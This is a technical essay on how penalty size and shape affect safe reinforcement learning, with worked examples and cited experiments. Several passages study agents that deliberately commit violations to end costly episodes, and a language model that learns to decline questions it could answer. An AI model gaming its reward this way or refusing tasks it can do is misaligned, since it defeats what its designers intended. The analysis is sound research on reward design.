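Some algorithms reward randomness directly, to keep the agent from settling on one behaviour too early. They add a bonus based on entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it picks evenly among four. The bonus is the entropy multiplied by a setting called the temperature, α.

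In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show why a higher temperature, α, calls for a larger penalty. The best policy under an entropy bonus chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the value of the action, including future bonuses. In a state with one safe action and one unsafe one, the agent chooses the unsafe action less than 1% of the time only if that action's value is lower than the safe one's by more than α ln 99, or about 4.6α. The required gap is about 0.46 at a temperature of 0.1 and 9.2 at a temperature of 2.

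The gap also tends to be harder to create because an agent can keep collecting bonuses after a violation. Massiani and colleagues use a version of cliff walking in which an agent that falls is stuck at the bottom. It still has all four actions there, but none has any effect, so it can choose at random and collect the full bonus at every step. With their discount factor of 0.95, these bonuses add up to a discounted total of about 27.7α. A safe agent at the edge has to avoid one of its four actions, so it forgoes some of the bonus. After falling, an agent also stops incurring the step cost of 1.

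Their proof gives a sufficient penalty that grows linearly with the temperature. In the cliff experiments, too, any fixed penalty eventually became too small as the temperature rose. Their results also agree with Thomas and colleagues' bound on delay. If the penalty arrives only at the violation itself, the required penalty grows exponentially with the longest time an agent can spend in irrecoverable states. Penalising the agent as soon as it enters such a state would reduce the required penalty, but the designer would have to know which states are irrecoverable.

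A large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy completely safe in the setting studied, provided there is no entropy bonus. An entropy bonus makes the optimal policy give every action some probability, so no finite penalty can rule out a violation. But a finite penalty can still make the most likely action in every state a safe one. Designers often use only the most likely action after training, so this may be enough for safe deployment, though it doesn't prevent violations during training.

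The bonus can also improve safety. If the penalty is large enough, a high temperature makes an agent keep its distance from danger, because fewer actions are safe near the edge. Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated pendulum to lean as far as it could towards an angle that it couldn't hold, with a penalty of 90 for tipping past horizontal. They then disturbed it with random pushes of up to half its maximum force. Pendulums trained at a temperature of 0.1 stayed up in 16% of attempts, and those trained at 0.5 stayed up in all of them, but the higher temperature also kept them more upright and so further from their target. In a similar experiment with a one-legged hopping robot, some agents trained at high temperatures stood still.

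Scheikl and colleagues set the entropy bonus to zero in all their experiments. Their agents still moved the scissors with some random noise but got no reward for the randomness, so this reason for a larger penalty doesn't apply to their results.

The shape of a penalty can also leave small violations undeterred. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, study agents that explore as widely as possible while keeping a quantity such as energy use under a limit. Their main method penalises the square of the excess over the limit. Squaring makes the problem smoother and so easier to optimise, but the penalty for a very small excess is close to zero. If each unit of excess earns the agent 1 and the penalty is 5 times the square, the agent does best with an excess of 0.1. Multiplying the penalty by ten reduces the excess to 0.01,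 but no increase brings it to zero. A penalty proportional to the excess would remove it entirely if the penalty per unit were more than 1. Wolf and colleagues therefore guarantee that any violation stays within a chosen tolerance. This is reasonable for an energy budget, but less so when even a small violation can cause serious injury, such as a cut artery.

### Ending the episode at a violation

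Many designers end the episode when the agent commits a violation, so the agent loses all later rewards. This adds to the punishment if those rewards would have been positive in total, but offsets some of it if they would have been negative.

Suppose each step costs 0.1, the discount factor is 0.995, and an agent that has not learned to complete the task has 500 steps left. If it carries on to the time limit, it loses

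0.1 × (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.995) ≈ 18.4

An agent gains from any violation that ends the episode for a single penalty below 18.4. If the penalty were 10, the agent would learn to commit a violation as soon as possible. With 100 steps left, it would lose only 7.9 by carrying on, so the same penalty would deter it. The incentive to quit is therefore strongest at the start of the episode.

Now suppose the agent can complete the task in 200 more steps and earns 50 at the end. After discounting, the reward is worth 18.3 and the step penalties total 12.7. The agent can expect to gain about 5.7 by continuing, so it has no reason to end the episode even if the violation carries no penalty. But an agent starts out unable to complete the task, and if it learns to end the episode early before it learns to finish, it may never discover that finishing gives a higher return.

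Scheikl and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their early experiments, when ending episodes at a violation made learning more likely to fail. They suggest that an agent can do better to "accept a one-time punishment" than to let negative rewards accumulate. The reward in the cloth exercise could have this effect, because it subtracts the scissors' distance from the path at every step. However, they published no figures from those experiments and didn't test the explanation. The agents may instead have had too little practice. If an episode ends at the first bad cut, an agent that always goes wrong near the start of the line never sees the rest of it.

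The rope-cutting exercise kept early termination for attempts that can no longer succeed. Its default reward doesn't penalise time or distance, so an agent loses nothing by staying still and can't gain by failing on purpose.

Thomas and colleagues avoided this problem even though they ended episodes at violations in all four of their walking and running tasks. Their algorithm assigns a violation the value −C/(1 − γ), as if the episode had continued with a penalty of C at every step forever, instead of treating the end as a state with no further rewards. Their bound on C makes this value lower than that of any safe future.

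The pendulum experiment is closer to the example with a negative reward at every step, because the pendulum can't hold its target angle and tipping over ends the episode. An upright pendulum is 40 degrees from the target, so it loses 0.49 per step (the square of the angle in radians), or about 42 over a full episode of 200 steps with a discount factor of 0.99. The penalty of 90 is more than twice that, so staying upright is better than tipping over. A penalty of 20 would have been too small for an agent that had learned only to stay upright.

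In this experiment, ending the episode early also punished the agent, because it could collect no more entropy bonuses. Massiani and colleagues describe this as equivalent to an additional penalty that grows with the temperature. Raising the temperature therefore requires a smaller increase in the explicit penalty than it otherwise would. In their cliff experiments, falling didn't end the episode, so the agents didn't face this additional penalty.

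When the agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proposes an action that looks too dangerous, a backup policy takes over and steers it to safety. The episode ends only for the learner, which is treated as having entered a state it can't leave, with a reward of −1. In experiments, this led to far fewer safety violations during training than standard safe-learning methods, and the final policy performed well without the backup. A penalty of only 1 can be enough if ordinary rewards are never negative, because the learner also loses everything it could still have earned.

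Losing future rewards isn't always enough to deter unsafe behaviour, however. In the Safety Gym test, a collision carried a penalty of 1 and ended the episode, so a robot that collided lost the chance to reach more goals. Robots without the learned penalty still preferred fast, risky routes. A robot that expects to collide sooner or later has less future reward to lose, so it has less reason to take a slower, safer route.

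A designer who wants to end episodes at violations can fix the incentive in two ways. The designer can make the penalty larger than the worst loss the agent could suffer by continuing, which is 18.4 in the example, or remove the negative reward for each step, so that doing nothing returns 0 and any penalty makes a deliberate violation worse than waiting. The standard versions of several walking tasks go further and reward the agent for every step it survives. Thomas and colleagues removed this reward from their tasks because it builds the safety goal into the task reward. In a task with an end, a reward for surviving can also discourage the agent from finishing, as the reward for holding the loop in place did in the loop exercise.

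## How penalties suppress exploration

A penalty large enough to deter a skilled agent from unsafe behaviour can prevent a novice from becoming skilled. After an early violation, the agent lowers its estimate of the action's value, takes the action less often, and gathers too little new evidence to correct the estimate.

### The avoidance loop

Suppose the agent that controls the scissors has two options at every step. Doing nothing earns 0, and closing the blades earns 1 for a good cut and −P for a bad one. The example leaves out future rewards to keep the arithmetic short. The agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, and its value estimates for both options start at 0. On a random 5% of steps, it picks the lower-rated option.

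If the first cut is bad and P is 10, the estimate for cutting becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−10 − 0) = −1. Doing nothing now has the higher estimate, so the agent cuts only about once every 20 steps. Each good cut moves the estimate a tenth of the way to 1. The estimate goes from −1 to −0.8, then to −0.62, and rises above 0 after seven good cuts in a row, which takes about 140 steps. If P is 100, the estimate falls to −10, and the agent needs 23 good cuts in a row, or about 460 steps, to bring it back above 0.

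| P | Estimate after one bad cut | Good cuts needed in a row | Steps needed with 5% random picks | Average wait for the next cut under the Boltzmann rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 1 | 20 | 2 steps |
| 10 | −1 | 7 | 140 | 4 steps |
| 100 | −10 | 23 | 460 | about 22,000 steps |

With random picks, raising P from 10 to 100 only about triples the recovery time, and even 460 steps are a tiny fraction of the ten million in a surgical training run. A larger penalty delays recovery far more under the Boltzmann rule (at the same setting as in Murphy's comparison), because the chance of trying the action again shrinks exponentially as the gap between the estimates grows.

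Further bad cuts are a bigger danger than the first one. At P = 10, an agent that cuts well 95% of the time earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 per cut, so it ought to cut. But it has a 30% chance of making at least one bad cut in the seven it needs, and each bad cut lowers the estimate by about one point.

An agent that has just started training is in a worse position, because its success rate is far below the level at which cutting beats doing nothing. That level is P/(1 + P), which is 91% at P = 10 and 99% at P = 100. The agent's low estimate of the value of cutting is therefore accurate, but it can only get better at cutting by cutting, and it now does so in one step out of 20.

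At moderate penalties, early violations do more harm than late ones. If the estimate has already reached 0.9, a bad cut at P = 10 lowers it to −0.19, and two good cuts bring it back above 0. At P = 100, the timing hardly matters. The estimate drops to −9.19, and the agent needs 23 good cuts to bring it back above 0, as many as after a bad cut at the start.

The same loop appears in studies of human learning, where it is called the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that it occurs even when a learner only tries an option less often after a bad start, without avoiding it completely. In one example, the payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. After the new payoffs, a first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17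 on average, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Learners therefore end up with an average belief of −0.14 about an option that is worth 0. If the standard deviation is 5, the average belief is −0.7. A larger penalty has a similar effect because it widens the gap between good and bad outcomes. The bias disappears as the number of tries grows, so an agent that keeps exploring will eventually correct it.

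### Policies that settle on inaction

A policy-gradient method can fall into the same trap. Let p be the probability that the policy cuts, and m the average reward for a cut at the agent's present skill. Since doing nothing earns 0, the policy's average reward is pm. Networks usually compute p by passing a number v through an S-shaped curve, and the effect of a small change in v on the average reward is then

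p(1 − p)m

An agent that cuts well 60% of the time earns an average reward per cut of m = 0.6 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 when the penalty is P = 10. When the probability of cutting is p = 0.5, the gradient is −0.85, so training makes cutting less likely. Once p has fallen to 0.01, the gradient is only −0.034 and the policy hardly changes. The average reward has risen from −1.7 to −0.034, which looks like steady improvement on a training curve, although the agent has almost stopped cutting.

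The gradient is just as weak in the other direction. If the agent's aim improved to 95%, m would be +0.45, and the gradient towards cutting would be 0.11 at p = 0.5 but 0.0045 at p = 0.01, about 25 times smaller. An entropy bonus helps only if it is large compared with the penalty. At m = −3.4, the best policy still cuts about 3% of the time with a temperature of 1, but practically never with 0.1.

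*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this collapse in language models that get a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a fixed penalty for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions, where answering everything would give a negative average reward. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering an easy question, measured on a set of 500, fell from 1 to below 0.01. The model could still answer correctly, getting 94% to 97% of these questions right when the researchers forced it to respond. When they removed the rewards and penalties for the hard questions, it kept answering the easy ones.

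This control experiment shows that penalties for hard questions had stopped the model from answering easy ones, through harmful generalisation. Che and colleagues also prove that a policy with a separate adjustable number for each question learns to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones, rather than collapsing. This guarantee does not extend to a network that shares its parameters across questions.

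The collapse may not be permanent. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as quickly and stayed nearly silent for about 6,000 updates, but then began to answer again. That was a single run, and the smaller model showed no recovery in 8,000 updates.

Some algorithms largely cancel the effect of a bigger penalty. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts earn the same reward and the other commits a violation, that attempt gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, whether P is 1 or 100. In *TAP* (2026), multiplying the penalties by 4 or 8 under GRPO left most episodes in the risky setting ending in a violation. Che and colleagues found that when answers are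 rare, this scaling makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1. The agent then learns to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, whatever penalty the designer set for errors.

### Primacy bias

The avoidance loop deprives the agent of evidence, but a neural network can also fail to use evidence it already has. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe how deep RL agents tend to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. They demonstrated this on a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to run. After the first 100 steps, they updated its networks 100,000 times on data from those steps alone, then resumed normal training, but the agent had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

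In a second test, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a fresh agent given the first agent's stored experience learned quickly, so the data had been good enough to learn from. Nikishin and colleagues therefore suggest resetting some or all of the network from time to time while keeping the stored experience. Across a set of simulated control tasks, this raised one algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656.

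Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, argue that penalties make primacy bias worse, because early violations discourage exploration and so narrow the data the agent learns from. They also tried resetting the agent's network, but the agent then committed significantly more violations during training and did not perform significantly better. One likely reason is that a cautious agent has stored few successes for the fresh network to learn from. The agent also has to relearn what to avoid after each reset.

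### The Island Navigation experiment

Mani and colleagues demonstrated the loop in Island Navigation, a small grid world in which an agent must cross an island without entering the water. At each step, the agent must move left, right, up or down. Reaching the goal earns a reward. Entering the water brings a heavy penalty and ends the episode. Episodes also end after 100 steps.

An agent could memorise a sequence of moves in a single fixed layout, so Mani and colleagues made four layouts with different starts, goals and water cells, and picked one at random for each episode. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQN), which use Q-learning with a neural network, and received an image of the whole grid. Some also received the distance from their current cell to the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical steps.

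Agents that received the distance learned low values for cells next to the water and high values for cells three steps away. They explored much of the island and found the best route. Agents that received only the image learned low values everywhere. They explored at first but soon stopped, then shuttled between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. Shuttling avoids the penalty and is the closest an agent can get to doing nothing when it has to move. These agents stayed out of the water but failed to reach the goal consistently.

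The image showed every water cell, so it contained all the information the agents needed. But after early penalties, they gathered too little experience to learn to connect the image with danger. A single extra number prevented this under the same penalty.

The comparison doesn't show how large the penalty had to be, because Mani and colleagues varied the observation. The distance may also have helped the agents find their way, apart from any effect on their caution. Still, the uniformly low values and the early end of exploration are what the avoidance loop predicts. (In practice nobody hands the agent such a distance, so Mani and colleagues went on to train a network to predict the number of steps to a violation.)

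Mani and colleagues trained a simulated hand to turn a pen without dropping it. The algorithm, constrained policy optimization, tries to keep the expected number of drops below a limit, and they regard a lower limit as equivalent to a heavier penalty. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also turned it less well. At a limit of 0.01 drops per episode, the hand stopped moving altogether.

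### Raising the penalty

The problem is particularly awkward for a robot arm that has to touch things, because the contact it needs closely resembles the contact it must avoid. In *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025), the aim was for a simulated arm to learn five different ways to press a button on a box without hitting the rest of the box. With the normal reward, the penalty grows with the force of the collision, up to 0.2 per step.

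When the researchers raised this penalty significantly, a standard method for learning diverse behaviours ended with returns near zero, and its policies never touched the button. Adding noise to the network's parameters did not help, even at the normal penalty. A clumsy agent incurs more penalties when it explores more, and the noise led to frequent collisions with the box. The resulting policies tended to leave the button alone.

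Their remedy is to find successful movements before training the policy. Each candidate movement is a smooth curve defined by a few control points. A search algorithm tries many curves in simulation and keeps adjusting them towards high returns and variety. Reinforcement learning then starts with the best quarter of these movements in its stored experience, and half of every training batch comes from them. The agent therefore keeps seeing that pressing the button earns reward, even while its own attempts go badly. Raising the penalty still lowered returns, but they stayed much higher than with the standard method, and all the policies pressed the button.

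This breaks the loop at the point where new evidence runs out. But the search has to find successful movements under the same penalty, and it causes collisions along the way, so it suits a simulator much better than a real robot. Braun and colleagues tested a raised penalty on only one task, so we don't know how widely the remedy applies.

Other experiments compared penalties of different sizes. In *OptLayer* (2017), a simulated robot arm never learned to avoid an obstacle when the collision penalty was 20. With a penalty of 1,000, the arm collided less often but explored too little. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) describes a similar test on simulated pedestrians trained with PPO. Penalties up to 1 had the expected effect, but larger ones lowered the share of pedestrians who reached their destination. The largest penalty, 20, also gave the lowest energy use, since pedestrians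 who barely move use little energy. Choosing a penalty by energy use alone would therefore have selected the worst setting.

### The SafeLife sweep

SafeLife is a set of grid puzzles built on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. The agent must complete a task and incurs a penalty for disturbing patterns unrelated to that task. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports the effects of varying the size of this penalty across three tasks.

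In the first task, agents had to remove patterns. Performance and safety varied little among small penalty coefficients. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and as the coefficient rose further, side effects soon fell to near zero because the agents had stopped attempting the task. No intermediate value worked well, because safety improved only after performance had fallen, and over part of the range both were poor.

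The sudden drop in reward could happen even if the agents had learned the best policy. If every unit of reward comes with about the same amount of damage, the best policy switches from full effort to none at a single penalty size. The range of penalties where both reward and safety were poor is stronger evidence that the agents failed to learn. A fully trained agent gives up reward only in return for less damage, because otherwise the higher-reward behaviour would still score better. Agents that earn less reward without being safer haven't found the best policy for their penalty, as one would expect if they had stopped exploring too early.

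The second task, creating patterns in marked squares, was harder, because other patterns were in the way. Weights & Biases scored the agents by this formula:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for all 1,000 steps scores 0. Every trained agent scored below 0 at every penalty tried. The agents could earn a moderately high reward or cause little damage, but not both.

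The third task was to reach an exit through two kinds of terrain. Green patterns are fragile, and walking beside them usually destroys them. Yellow patterns keep regenerating at random, so any disturbance soon vanishes. The safe policy is to walk through yellow and avoid green, but the agents did not learn to do this reliably at any penalty. Larger penalties reduced the damage but did not make it small. Even with larger penalties, the agents never learned which patterns they could safely disturb. This was the main problem, whereas in the first task it was that the agents gave up.

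### Where penalties speed up learning

Penalties can also help an agent learn faster. Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, trained a simulated robot arm to insert a square peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. Pressing too hard counted as a collision and ended the episode. Agents penalised for collisions reached a reward of 100 within 12,000 steps, while agents without the penalty took up to 20,000. The penalty also reduced collisions during training for all eight versions of the controller, from 392 to 183 in the best case but only from 457 to 451 in the worst.

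The size of the penalty explains part of the difference. Completing the insertion earned 200 and a collision cost 10. If success earns R, trying beats doing nothing when the success rate is above P/(R + P):

| Task | Gain from success | Loss from a violation | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example with P = 100 | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| Worked example with P = 10 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Cutting one rope | 15 | 5 | 25% |
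| Inserting a peg | 200 | 10 | 5% |

In the peg task, an agent that is still learning already has reason to keep trying if it inserts the peg in one attempt out of ten. In the rope task, an agent that picks one of five ropes at random succeeds slightly too rarely for its rewards to offset its penalties.

The peg agent also had a good deal of help. Its reward rose as the peg neared its goal, so it got feedback on its progress long before its first success. A conventional controller already steered the peg towards the hole, and the agent only had to correct the path and adjust the controller's settings. Even an agent that contributed nothing would keep approaching the hole and gathering experience there. The agent could also sense the contact force, which determined whether a contact was a violation. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues report that agents without the penalty kept getting stuck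 in episodes that ended early in a collision. The penalty therefore gave the agent useful information about a mistake that would otherwise have held it back.

A piano-playing robot hand benefited in a similar way. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World*, Zeulner, Crämer and colleagues (2025) gave it a bonus of 0.5 whenever no part of it except the fingertips touched the piano. Losing the bonus works like a small penalty. The hand learned faster with the bonus, but eventually played equally well without it. Agents without the bonus spent longer forcing their fingertips into the simulated piano before they learned to press the keys properly. Playing well required avoiding the violation, so the penalty encouraged behaviour the hand had to learn anyway.

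The best penalty for proposing unsafe actions depends on the task, so a designer can't assume that a penalty that works well in one task will work well in another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a navigation task with an obstacle always between the start and the goal, so the best safe action is right at the edge of what is allowed. A low penalty worked best in that task. A simulated drone needed a higher one, and every penalty tried worked for a pendulum.

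A penalty can be very effective without stopping an agent from acting. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a winding path that sometimes left its permitted lane. With a low penalty, the vehicle stayed in its lane in only 1.8% of episodes, with a typical sideways error of 0.53 metres from the path. With a high penalty, it stayed in its lane in every episode, but the error rose to 1.11 metres. Staying in the lane made some error unavoidable, but their own method, which corrects unsafe actions, was equally safe with an error of 0.53 metres, so about half the error under the high penalty came from excess caution. The vehicle kept driving because it lost reward at every step for straying from the path, and would have lost a lot by standing still.

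Penalising inaction has its own risk when a violation ends the episode, because the agent can avoid further penalties by committing one. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm has to reach a target among pillars and is penalised at every step based on its distance from the target. In early runs where a collision ended the episode, agents without an extra safety term in the reward eventually collided every time. The researchers then let episodes continue after a collision.

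The cloth-cutting exercise resembles peg insertion until the scissors reach the line. After that, an inexperienced agent loses almost nothing by waiting and risks a violation with every cut, so it has reason to cut only if the penalty for a violation is small.

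## Why look-alike states narrow the range of workable penalties

Even a skilled agent has reason to hold back if it can't tell whether it is in a safe state or an unsafe one. This can happen in three ways. The two states may produce identical observations. The observations may differ on average but be so noisy that any single one leaves some doubt. Or the observations may differ clearly while the agent's neural network still gives them nearly the same value. In the first two cases, the agent lacks information that further training can't supply, while in the third it has the information but hasn't yet learned to use it.

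### When the agent can't be sure

Suppose a cut gains the agent g wherever it lands, and also costs P if it is off the line. (The gain g includes any later rewards that the cut brings closer.) Let q be the probability that the cut is a violation, given what the agent has observed. Cutting then earns g − qP on average and waiting earns 0, so cutting pays only if

q < g/P

At P = 10g, the agent should cut only if it is more than 90% sure that the blade is on the line.

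The deterrence threshold comes from the same arithmetic, but here the penalty may deter a cut that the designer wants. To deter a cut that is certain to be a violation, P has to exceed g. To keep the agent cutting at all, P has to stay below g/q, where q is the risk when the agent has its best view of the line. The workable penalties lie between g and g/q, and doubt lowers the upper limit. (If a cut off the line gained nothing, both limits would be lower by g.)

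Suppose safe and unsafe states produce identical images, and the blade is off the line in a quarter of the situations that produce a certain image. The upper limit on the penalty is then 4g. Below that limit, the agent cuts whenever it receives the image and damages the cloth a quarter of the time, while above it the agent never cuts on that image. Cutting only some of the time doesn't help, because the average return is g − qP multiplied by the share of occasions on which the agent cuts, which is highest when the agent either always cuts or never does. No penalty will make the agent keep the good cuts and drop the bad ones. A penalty between g and 4g deters only the violations that the agent can recognise.

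q also depends on how the agent usually reaches the image. If a clumsy agent's blade is off the line in half of these cases, the upper limit on the penalty is 2g. For a skilled agent whose blade is off the line in one case out of 20, the limit is 20g. A penalty of 10g would therefore stop the clumsy agent from cutting but not the skilled one, even though both receive the same image.

Researchers model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the probability of each observation depends on the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) explains that the agent can use its history to infer how probable each state is. These probabilities make up its belief, and q is the total probability of the states where cutting would be a violation. Remembering past observations and actions can therefore widen the range of workable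 penalties. Suppose q is 50% based on the image alone, but the agent's last few movements are four times as likely if the blade is on the line as if it is off the line. Then q falls to 20%, and the upper limit on the penalty rises from 2g to 5g.

An agent without enough memory can literally get lost. In one of the surgical exercises, the agent has to steer a camera around the abdomen to find a marked point. Scheikl and colleagues note that it can lose its way once the camera shows only the abdominal wall, because it can't tell from a featureless picture where the camera is.

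Some designers want no violations at all. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) requires every policy used during training to satisfy a safety constraint, and notes that the best such policy may earn less reward than one trained without the constraint. In some cases the agent loses all of the reward. If it must avoid any action that would be unsafe in some state it can't rule out, it can't cut when there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the blade is off the line. A designer who wants the agent to cut under uncertainty has to accept some risk of a violation.

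### A corridor two millimetres wide

Invented numbers show how quickly noise narrows the range. Suppose the safe strip is 2 millimetres wide, so a cut is safe if the blade is within 1 millimetre of the centre. The blade appears to be exactly in the centre, which is the best view the agent can have. Its true position differs from the apparent one by an error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The risk q is then the chance that the error exceeds 1 millimetre in either direction:

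q = 2 [1 − Φ(1/s)]

Here s is in millimetres, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Position error s | Risk q when the blade appears centred | Workable penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 0.006% | g to about 15,800g |
| 0.5 mm | 4.6% | g to 22g |
| 1 mm | 32% | g to 3.2g |

With an error of 0.25 millimetres, the designer can choose almost any penalty above g. With an error of 1 millimetre, the penalty has to fall in a narrow range, so the designer needs a good estimate of g. Doubling the error from 0.25 to 0.5 millimetres lowers the upper limit on the penalty by a factor of about 700, because large errors are so rare on a bell curve.

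Real images may also mislead the agent for reasons other than the ordinary error. Suppose glare on the cloth, for example, makes one image in 100 badly misleading, and the agent can't tell which images are affected. If cutting on such an image always goes wrong, q is at least 1% and the upper limit is at most 100g, however small the ordinary error is.

A penalty inside the workable range still costs the agent some good cuts. When the blade appears to be nearer the edge of the strip, q is higher, so the agent stops cutting there first. With s at 0.5 millimetres and apparent positions spread evenly across the strip, the results are:

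| P | The agent cuts if the blade appears within | Share of its cuts that are violations |
|---|---|---|
| 2g | 1.00 mm of the centre | 20% |
| 5g | 0.58 mm | 10% |
| 10g | 0.35 mm | 6% |
| 20g | 0.10 mm | 5% |

Raising the penalty from 2g to 20g eliminates nine tenths of the cuts but only lowers the share of cuts that are violations from 20% to 5%. No penalty can bring that share below 4.6%, the risk when the blade appears centred. The lost cuts matter less if the agent can reposition the scissors, because a heavy penalty then gives it a reason to line them up before cutting.

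Combining several images can also help. If four images have independent errors, averaging them reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.25 millimetres and raises the upper limit from 22g to 15,800g. The cloth-cutting agents received their four most recent observations together, but these were a tenth of a second apart, so a fold that hid the line in one would probably hide it in the others.

Another surgical exercise shows how much image resolution can matter. The agent pulls on soft tissue until a mark on it lines up with a target in the picture. With images of 64 by 64 pixels and a mark that changed position between attempts, agents succeeded about 95% of the time when the mark had to come within 5 millimetres of the target, but only 40% of the time when it had to come within 2. With images of 128 by 128 pixels, success at 2 millimetres rose to 100%. The exercise has no violation comparable to a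 bad cut, so it doesn't show how finer images affect the range of workable penalties. Scheikl and colleagues didn't report a comparison of image resolutions for the cloth.

Finer images made no significant difference to final success in the reaching exercise, where the agent has to judge depth from tiny changes in the apparent size of two spheres. Scheikl and colleagues suspect that the network's image filters were the wrong size for such small features. If so, the finer images contained useful detail that the network couldn't pick up.

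### When the network blurs a visible difference

Suppose the safe and unsafe observations are distinct and equally common, but the network hasn't fully separated their values. Let h be the share of the penalty that generalisation spreads to the safe neighbour. The estimate for a safe cut is then g − hP instead of g, so the agent makes the cut only if

h < g/P

This is the earlier rule with h in place of q. But blurring also raises the lower limit. The estimate for the bad cut is g − (1 − h)P, because a share h of the penalty spreads to the safe observation, so P has to exceed g/(1 − h) to deter the cut. If h is 0.1, the workable range runs from 1.1g to 10g. If h is 0.25, it runs from 1.3g to 4g, and at 0.5 it disappears.

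*CACTO-BIC* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with trajectory planning, shows the same two-sided error. In a one-dimensional problem, the true value jumps at the boundary between two regions. The network learned a slope instead of a jump, so its estimates near the boundary were too high in some places and too low in others.

The amount of blurring depends on how one update affects other observations. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, use this approximation for a small update after observation x′:

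change in Q(x) ≈ −2η K(x, x′) × error at x′

The error is the estimate minus its target, and η is the learning rate. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the estimates for x and x′ respond to changes in the network's parameters. If K(x, x′) is 90% of K(x′, x′), a correction at x′ shifts the estimate at x 90% as much as it shifts the estimate at x′.

With just two observations, one safe and one unsafe, the whole course of training follows from this formula. Let k be the relative similarity, 0.9 in the example, and suppose both estimates start at 0 and the agent makes both cuts equally often. The network soon learns the average value of the two cuts. It learns the difference between them much more slowly, at a rate proportional to 1 − k. Once it has learned the average,

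h ≈ ½ e^(−(1 − k)t)

Here t is the amount of training, measured so that one unit would reduce the error on an isolated observation to 37% of its size. The agent starts to make safe cuts again when h falls below g/P, which takes ln(P/2g)/(1 − k) units:

| Similarity k | Training needed at P = 20g | Training needed at P = 200g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 460 |

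Making the penalty ten times as large only doubles the training needed, while raising the similarity from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten. In both cases h keeps falling as long as the agent keeps making both kinds of cut, but q in the corridor does not change. With an image error of 1 millimetre, a third of the cuts that look centred go wrong, and a million more images with the same error would only make that estimate more precise.

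### Why sharp boundaries take so long to learn

Networks with many inputs show the same pattern, which researchers call spectral bias. Networks tend to learn the parts of a function that vary slowly with the input (low frequencies) before the parts that vary rapidly (high frequencies). The value of cutting drops abruptly by P at the edge of the line, and such a step contains a lot of high-frequency detail.

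Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten waves, with between 5 and 50 cycles across the input range. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. By analogy, a heavier penalty makes the step at the edge of the line taller, but won't necessarily make the network learn its exact position sooner.

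Rahaman and colleagues also found that randomly disturbing a trained network's parameters degraded high frequencies much more than low ones. Training on other parts of the task might therefore blur a learned boundary again, although random disturbances are only a rough stand-in for further training.

Most of the theory concerns simple inputs, but Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, also found the bias in networks that classify photographs. Changes that made these networks more accurate tended to make their outputs vary faster overall, but more slowly close to examples of each class. A cutting agent needs roughly this pattern, with values that stay steady while the blade is well inside the line and change abruptly at the edge. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) shows a classifier's boundary after 1, 100, 1,000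 and 10,000 passes through the data. The boundary starts out coarse and gains fine detail only later. Choosing another training algorithm may not avoid the problem, since *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the bias with quasi-Newton methods as well.

On a small problem, Yang and colleagues traced the blurring to too little training rather than to the agent's use of its own predictions in its training targets. The state was a number between 0 and 1, and the agent had two actions. They could calculate the true values, which were jagged even though the rules were simple. After 400 passes through the data, a four-layer network trained by Q-learning still smoothed over much of the detail. It did the same when trained directly on the true values, and a twelve-layer network was no better. The original network fitted well after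 2,000 passes through the same data.

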